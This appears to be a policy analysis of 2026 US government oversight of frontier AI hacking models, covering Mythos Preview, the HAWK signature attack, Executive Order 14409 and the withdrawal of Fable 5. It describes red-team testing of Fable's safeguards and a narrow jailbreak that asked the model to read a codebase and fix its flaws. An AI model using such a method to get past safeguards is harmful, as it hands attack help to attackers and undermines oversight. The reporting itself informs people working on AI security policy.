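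Mythos Preview improved most on earlier models at writing exploits. Anthropic gave known flaws in the Firefox browser to Mythos Preview and to Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

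Outsiders could check little of this at first because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic would not describe them until the makers had fixed them. It published hashes of some of its reports so that it could later prove it had written them by April. Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. A company that sells AI benefits from a reputation for very powerful models, so an independent test was stronger evidence than these checks.

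Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges set by Britain's AI Security Institute, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-guarded target. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large step forward, but they do not confirm the company's count of flaws.

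### Whom Anthropic told, and who got the model

The public first heard of Mythos in late March, when Fortune reported on draft documents that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. Within days, Axios reported that the company was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. Anthropic said in April that it had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, among others. In the week of the announcement, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the threat. The officials were passing on a company's warning, whereas in 2013 the FBI had told bank executives what the government knew about their attackers.

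Anthropic named its access programme Project Glasswing and listed eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before other developers built models with similar abilities.

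The NSA chooses partners for its Collaboration Center in much the same way, by how many machines they can protect. But Anthropic drew up the list itself, and no law required it to explain why it left anyone out. A water company or a small hospital had to wait for its suppliers' patches. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors in Anthropic, although they would appear on almost any list based on how many people depend on their software.

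Anthropic's control over access was also imperfect. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Mythos Preview without permission through an Anthropic contractor's systems. Anthropic investigated and said it had no evidence that the group had reached its own systems.

Government agencies had uneven access to Mythos Preview. Axios reported in April that CAISI was testing the model and the NSA was using it, but that CISA did not have it. The NSA's use was odd after the president's February order against Anthropic's technology, especially since the agency's parent, the Defense Department, had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

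CISA, the agency responsible for warning power companies and hospitals, knew about the model only from briefings. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies fully explained the difference in access, and it is not publicly known whether CISA had asked for it. Possible reasons are that CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, that the NSA had both a use for the model and people who could tell a serious exploit from a trivial one, and that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025.

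Axios could not find out how the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Most of the other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws, and the NSA may have done the same. A model that writes exploits would also help the agency break into foreign computers. There is no public evidence that it used Mythos Preview this way, but the agency would have good reason to keep such use secret.

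At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly because officials feared that the extra users would leave too little computing power for the government's own work. In June, the president signed an executive order on models with similar abilities.

### The state's old lead in cryptography

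Mythos Preview found mistakes that programmers had made. A weakness in an encryption algorithm is more serious, because it affects every program that uses the algorithm correctly. Making and breaking codes is also the NSA's oldest speciality, and for decades the agency knew more about it than university researchers did.

The best-documented example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed in the 1970s and the government adopted for unclassified data. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The NSA took part in the design, and neither it nor IBM would explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables. Critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them for its own use.

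In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If a particular difference in a table's input produces certain differences in its output more often than chance would, the pattern gradually reveals bits of the secret key. The method easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it well. The best version of the attack on DES needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion.

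Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in 1994. The designers knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the reasons for its design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the tables but also pressed for a shorter key, and the two sides settled on 56 bits. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine that found such a key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

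The NSA was about 16 years ahead of academic researchers, but not ahead of IBM, whose staff seem to have discovered the attack themselves. The state's particular advantage was that it could persuade a company to keep a discovery secret.

Nobody outside the NSA can say how much of that lead remains. Academic cryptography has grown enormously, and when NIST replaced DES in 2001, it chose a Belgian design after an open competition. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American codebreaking successes known in detail date from the Second World War, so there is little evidence of what those mathematicians have achieved since.

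### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which show who sent a message or published a program. A large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could forge most of the signatures now in use, so NIST has been looking for replacements. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, HAWK was one of nine candidates that advanced to the third round in May, after 18 months of evaluation.

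HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. The signer starts with a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation. Everyone can see the disguised lattice, but only someone who knows the transformation, or can work out an equivalent one, can sign. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, two cryptographers based in the Netherlands, had already shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would make the secret much easier to find, by reducing the problem to a lattice with roughly half as many dimensions. They had no symmetry that worked against HAWK, but Mythos Preview found one.

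The model worked for about 60 hours as a team of agents that exchanged messages, and used roughly $100,000 of computing. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave advice mainly on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. Skill in this field had until then required years of specialised training, but a developer with a strong enough model could now get some of that skill by paying for computing.

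The attack reduced the estimated work needed to recover a key, according to Anthropic's figures and those in The Hacker News (2026):

| Version of HAWK | Work before the attack | Work after it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target for researchers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

For the practice version, the work needed to recover a key fell by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million, and Anthropic's program can do it in under four hours on a large server. The two bigger versions, which were meant for real use, remain far too hard to break. (The figures for these two versions count elementary logic operations, so they are not directly comparable with the first row.) Anthropic described the result as halving HAWK's key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same protection. Keys that long would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete,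 and its designers withdrew it on 29 July.

Léo Ducas, one of those designers, did not consider HAWK completely broken and thought the model had taken the last step along a path that people had already mapped. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he recalled three or four earlier attacks that had come very close, and van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, but this does not show how soon someone would have found the attack without the model, because knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find.

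The disclosure was fairly simple because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic told the designers in June, gave advance copies of its research to the US government and some companies, and then published the method with working code. NIST, which is in charge of the standards, had advanced HAWK only weeks before the designers heard of the attack, so it presumably did not know about the weakness. The NSA might have known, but it would have had nothing to gain by forging signatures that nobody used yet.

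Anthropic published a second result the same day, an improved attack on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that replaced DES. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones of its kind, but it works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and is still wholly impractical. The model found it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Someone with the right training has to check a result like this on paper, whereas anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it. An agency with hundreds of professional codebreakers could probably do that paper check faster than Anthropic did, so the government may still have an advantage in judging such discoveries even when a company makes them.

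In its July post, Anthropic also asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness that put deployed systems at immediate risk. It thought academics, governments and industry would need to work out the answer together.

### The December disclosures

A less extreme version of this problem became public on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

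These two messages are compatible. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they have the means. A message recorded today may still be worth reading in ten years, and changing the algorithm later will not protect it. Replacing encryption across a large organisation also takes years, so work may have to start long before an attack is practical.

Many people still found the warning hard to interpret, partly because of its timing. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The attack had no practical effect, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to this research. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and a US official told Axios that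 people did not need to hoard food.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. They are unrelated to the research Anthropic published the week before and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

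The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

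The companies told the US government first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. At least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei identifies no sources for this account. The joint statement confirms the early reports to the government and the consultation that followed, but not Google's role.

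The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's main cyber defence agency, learned of the discovery through classified channels from the United States, its intelligence partner, according to the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. The NCSC got the news from another government even though Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from both companies.

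The British response was calmer than the American one. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems must move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and insisted that the deadline was not optional. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a national security matter and did not think criminals could exploit it. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people who keep their devices up to date will get it automatically. In the United States, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards, according to Soghoian, but did not name any algorithms.

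### A request to stop looking

The news alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the developers to pause this line of research, VandeHei reports. It is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI give an argument against such a pause in their joint statement. Cryptographers come to trust an algorithm because it survives repeated attacks, and finding a weakness early gives defenders more time. They cite Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also point out that there are laboratories outside the United States.

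The value of a pause depends on whether a foreign government is more likely to steal the discovery or to repeat it. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others with strong models could too, in which case a pause would gain little time. But a finished attack is easier to steal than to reinvent, and once a company has established that a weakness exists, it may not need to develop the attack further to warn people. The case for a pause is therefore stronger for building a full attack than for searching for weaknesses.

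The administration made a request, at least in the public account, and the companies cited no law that required them to report their findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it "critical" that developers act responsibly, as they had committed to do in an accord with the White House.

### When a company decides what to reveal

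When an American agency finds a flaw in a company's software, officials decide whether to tell the company, but in this case companies held the secret and decided to tell the government. They then consulted officials closely on what to make public and when. The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, VandeHei writes, so the government also had a say in the timing.

The developers had less reason than a spy agency to keep the weaknesses secret, because their business is not reading foreign messages and they depend on encryption to protect their customers and models. Their interests were therefore fairly close to the public's, but not identical. A company that learns of a weakness first can begin protecting itself before its competitors know they need to, and it might be slower to report a discovery that reflected badly on its products.

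Telling the government did not remove the conflict between spying and defence. The NSA now knows about weaknesses in algorithms used worldwide, including by the people it spies on. Keeping the details secret protects ordinary users until they can switch to safer algorithms, but it would also protect any intelligence operation that relied on the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Soghoian doubts that the government's process for weighing such decisions covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If it does not, officials from the Commerce Department and other civilian agencies may have had no formal vote.

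Full disclosure would have been risky too. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but a mathematical weakness can't be patched, so every bank, phone maker and government office has to replace the algorithm. Publishing the method at once would have given attackers years to use it against those who were slow to change. But saying almost nothing makes it hard for organisations to decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade will cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline. Naming the affected algorithms without explaining the attack might have been a reasonable compromise, although other researchers would then know where to look.

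### Whether the agencies already knew

The companies found these weaknesses before any government announced them, but the NSA or a foreign agency may have known about them for years. Soghoian thinks the main question is whether any agency did, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

The little public evidence available suggests that governments had not already made the discovery. Whitehouse called it new, and by VandeHei's account the NSA reacted with alarm. But Whitehouse may have meant that it was new to Britain, or new outside classified work, and an official who knew of an older classified discovery could not have said so. An agency that had been secretly using a weakness would also be alarmed to hear that two companies had found it, since others might soon find it too.

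If the NSA did not already know about these weaknesses, AI developers have overtaken it in part of the field where the government's technical lead was once greatest. If it did know, it kept its lead, but its secrecy hurt the public. Companies and governments had already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography but thought they had much more time, and an earlier warning would have let them make the change more slowly and cheaply.

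## Executive Order 14409: the NSA's classified benchmark and the June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the NSA responsible for using a classified test to decide which AI models are powerful enough as hacking tools to need special handling. Ten days later, long before the test was due, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

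The order followed Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos Preview. In May, Trump rejected a stricter version hours before he was due to sign it. That version would have given the government access to models 90 days before release. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The final version allows the government 30 days. David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI and reportedly led the opposition to the earlier version, called the cut a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

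### What the order sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can compare models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consultative role.

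The order is loosely drafted. Read literally, it assigns the director only the choice of threshold, but most commentators think it also assigns the director the decision on each model. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thinks the director also decides when developers may see the results.

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but wrote poor attack code would not qualify under the order's text.

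Everything that follows the designation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and it can choose those partners together with the government.

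Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The article adds that the order has no rule for when everyone else receives the model, so a developer and the government could in principle limit it to those partners indefinitely. The order also does not define a trusted partner, although early access to a strong hacking model would be valuable to a bank or a security firm. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen.

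The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it limits only how officials may read that section. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under other laws.

A separate section of the order deals with the software flaws that such models find. Mythos Preview had found flaws much faster than software makers could patch them. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

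The Treasury runs the clearinghouse, which is called Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating when the administration announced it and that providers of open-source software take part. Participation is voluntary, as it is in CISA's older threat feed, which many members left, so GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success will probably depend on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

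One reason to distrust the clearinghouse is that the NSA helped form it. A company that reports an unpatched flaw there may be telling an agency that would like to exploit it. The order has no rule on whether the NSA may exploit such a flaw before the maker fixes it. The terms for participating companies may include such a rule, but the government has not published them.

### A test the company cannot see

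A developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The developer may not learn how its model scored, either, because the agencies share their assessments "as appropriate" and the order does not oblige them to share any.

The NSA still depends on the developer for access to a model before release. After release, it can use the model as a customer would, but it would then be testing the version with safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid the label could therefore withhold its model from the NSA until launch day, although it would not know whether the model would receive the label, because it does not know the threshold.

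This creates a second imbalance. The developer knows how it trained the model and how earlier versions behaved, while the government knows the test questions, the pass mark and the result. The NSA's secrets in the 2011 pilot were about other people's malware, but under the order they are about the company's own product.

A developer that retrains a model to make it worse at writing exploits cannot check whether the new version falls below the threshold, so it has to ask the NSA. If it disagrees with the result, it cannot show that the NSA made a mistake. Its engineers would be well placed to recognise, for example, that the model had cheated, but only if they could read the record of the test. Some of them may hold clearances, but they could not discuss the details with the rest of the team.

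Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, and realistic questions may draw on flaws the government has not disclosed or methods it has watched foreign hackers use. But the NSA could tell a developer its score and the threshold without revealing the questions. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models, it kept some of its questions private but published the scores and described the kind of task. If the NSA's threshold were published, however, foreign governments would learn something about what the United States considers dangerous.

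### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from getting the hacking help that Mythos could give.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped the company test those safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. Anthropic had expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

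Another company then told the government that it had found a way around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government acted only after it had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks likewise wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*.

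At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter placed both models under export controls that covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside the country. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the controls also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. As written, they applied to the British testers too.

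Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the model off the American market too. The earlier requests to pause or withdraw it support that reading, because neither distinguished between Americans and foreigners.

Accounts of the evidence differ. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to police because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same answer as a defender.

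In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. The company later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the demonstrated exploit, according to the passage that 9to5Google quotes. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, foreign hackers could still do everything shown in the demonstration despite the controls.

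Officials had reason to worry, however, that the method could extract more from a model related to Mythos than the few trivial flaws in the demonstration. The Washington Examiner also relayed a report that linked the limits to suspected Chinese access. If the government had such intelligence, it may have been unable to put it in a letter to a company. Anthropic answered that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

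Some NSA analysts learned that Friday that they too would lose access to Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Only a week before, Trump had signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The analysts lost access to one of the strongest models because of a different department's decision, when their own agency was about to judge which models were dangerous.

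Talks between Anthropic and the government took the rest of June. In the last full week of the month, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again (DW). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

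Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help to block the reported behaviour. The classifier made Fable less useful because the model now sometimes hands over to the older Opus 4.8 during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also proposed to give government testers earlier access to future models and provide technical staff to work with them, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The episode therefore gave the government more access than it had under the testing agreement Anthropic signed in 2024.

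### Who knew what on 12 June

A company again knew before the government did. Amazon's researchers found the method and told the government, which led to the controls on another company's product. The government's own testers had already examined Fable without finding it. Narrow jailbreaks are so numerous that any one group will miss some, so this does not mean the testers did poor work.

Anthropic knew far more than the government about Fable in general. It had the results of all the tests and was keeping customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. But it had either not found this method itself or not thought it important. When the letter came, Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted it.

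Of the three, the government had the most power but the least technical knowledge. It also had no threshold to apply, because the classified benchmark was not due until 1 August. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department acted before the new testing process could have begun. Officials may have had intelligence about foreign users that neither company could have gathered, which would make the decision easier to defend. On the public evidence, however, they withdrew a widely used product because of one reported method that they had had little time to examine.

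The new classifier is weak evidence for either side. It suggests there was something to fix, but Anthropic had a strong reason to build it whether or not the danger was serious, because doing so helped get its models back on sale.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-5.6 models while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. It showed the government its plans and what the models could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, describes the partners as vetted by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said the government should not make this kind of process the long-term norm.

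On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with the general release, which followed on 9 July. The delay was 13 days, well under the 30 that the order allows. The government did not use export controls or any other legal power. Later that month Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026).

Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what officials looked for in those 13 days or whether they found anything, so the public cannot judge whether the two weeks made any difference to security. OpenAI knew what the models could do and what had just happened to Anthropic. The government knew at least what OpenAI had shown it. There is good reason to give defenders a head start when a model can find unknown flaws, and OpenAI already ran a programme to do that.

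### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by the deadline and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, drawn from people briefed on the meetings.

By that account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. This sounds broader than the order's test of hacking skill, but we can't tell how the two fit together without the text. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies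 to submit models close to the version they planned to release, which makes a test more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time for changes.

Companies that were not invited still did not know the rules, so a small developer could come close to the threshold without having read them. Axios's sources, however, expected many less advanced companies to fall outside the framework.

The framework also excludes open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that on the day of the meeting, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Start-ups and universities that can't afford the best closed models benefit from open ones, and a 30-day review might discourage American companies from releasing them while Chinese companies continued to do so.

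The exclusion is hard to justify as a security measure. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, but no company can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for the open models that the framework excludes. The exclusion matters less as long as open models remain weaker at hacking than the best closed ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with Kimi K3. CAISI can also test an open model after its release, but by then it can only warn people.

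The public has lost another source of information. On 30 June, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) sets out his argument that published results help outside researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, citing CAISI's work on DeepSeek. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, but he objected to replacing a public evaluator with a secret one.

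### The case for the NSA

The NSA is in some ways the obvious agency for this work. It writes exploits and watches foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model would give them anything new. CAISI needs help from the intelligence agencies to make that judgement. The NSA also has classified networks on which to test models against realistic targets. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the order will increase the government's knowledge of AI and its early access to new abilities, and that it standardises what companies such as OpenAI were already doing with trusted defenders.

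But the NSA also wants to use these models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. How the agency was using Mythos was unclear in April, but by August officials had told the New York Times that it was experimenting with versions of the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

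The NSA has mixed motives when it reviews a model. The longer a strong hacking model stays unreleased, the longer the NSA can use it before other countries' defenders have it too. No public evidence shows that this has influenced a decision, but the whole process is classified, so outsiders would be unlikely to find out. CISA, whose only job is defence, could have balanced the NSA's interests, but staff cuts have weakened it, and it has lost most of its senior career officials. The Brennan Center adds that the Treasury knows banking security well but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general.

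The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a government that collects sensitive details about many companies' models becomes a more attractive target for spies. The NSA is better protected than most agencies, but it lost its EternalBlue tool to thieves.

These arguments support having the NSA measure hacking ability. They support much less strongly letting it set the threshold and decide alone who hears the result. Both of those tasks depend less on the NSA's special skills, and both affect companies and defenders whose interests differ from the agency's.

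### Licensing without published standards

Commentators with very different politics have concluded that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary system of prior approval. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the same case at greater length in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Its full title refers to a "de facto" licensing system.

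Conner's argument, set out most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, relies on the sequence of events. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market after the company declined a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request and waited for approval. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that every developer will now treat a request as backed by a threat. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that a president could secretly use this power to favour one company over its rival, or to give one political party's organisation early access to a model. He does not claim that either has happened.

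The administration argues that formal rules would be worse. Cairncross said that regulation would strangle the industry and become obsolete within 48 hours, and called for a flexible arrangement in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly. He has a point about speed, since several developers released models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview within months, and a rule based on one model's score would soon have been outdated. But this is a reason to revise the rules often. The government could publish a seven-page framework, then a new version when it changed.

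The administration can also point out that the order itself carries no penalty. A developer can skip the 30 days or release a model while the government still has concerns. The Brennan Center agrees that this seems legally correct, but notes that developers know what else the government could do to them. Anthropic had particular reason to know, after its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Some critics suspected that the June controls continued that dispute, but allies of the administration denied it.

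The review has a weak legal basis. Just Security argues that the order cites no statute allowing compulsory review, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it without one. Export controls do rest on statutes, but the fit is awkward because Congress wrote those laws to keep technology from foreign countries, and in June officials used them in a way that also cut off every American customer.

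A company seeking an ordinary licence can at least read the standard in advance, normally receives reasons for a refusal, and can appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections when the letter arrived. In its June statement, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A week before the controls, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) had argued that the order built the right structure but failed to make it compulsory. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also asked for clear rules and complained of "constantly changing dictates", according to Fortune (2026). She and other Senate Democrats believe the uncertainty has driven American businesses to cheaper Chinese models.

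"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, when one leading developer could not sell its models without the government's permission and another waited for approval. It is harder to say whether the word describes the framework since August, because that would require knowing whether any developer has released a model against the government's advice, and what followed.

### The lawsuit, and the position in December 2026

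Protect Democracy, a group that brings cases over the use of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which products companies can sell, and which customers get them first, with no oversight from Congress or the public. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework that month, according to Semafor.

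The government agreed in September on which records it would look for, but on 30 October it refused to release any of them. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Date (2026) | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
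| The framework itself | 7 | 31 July | National security, a secrecy provision in another law, and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same secrecy provision, and commercial confidentiality |

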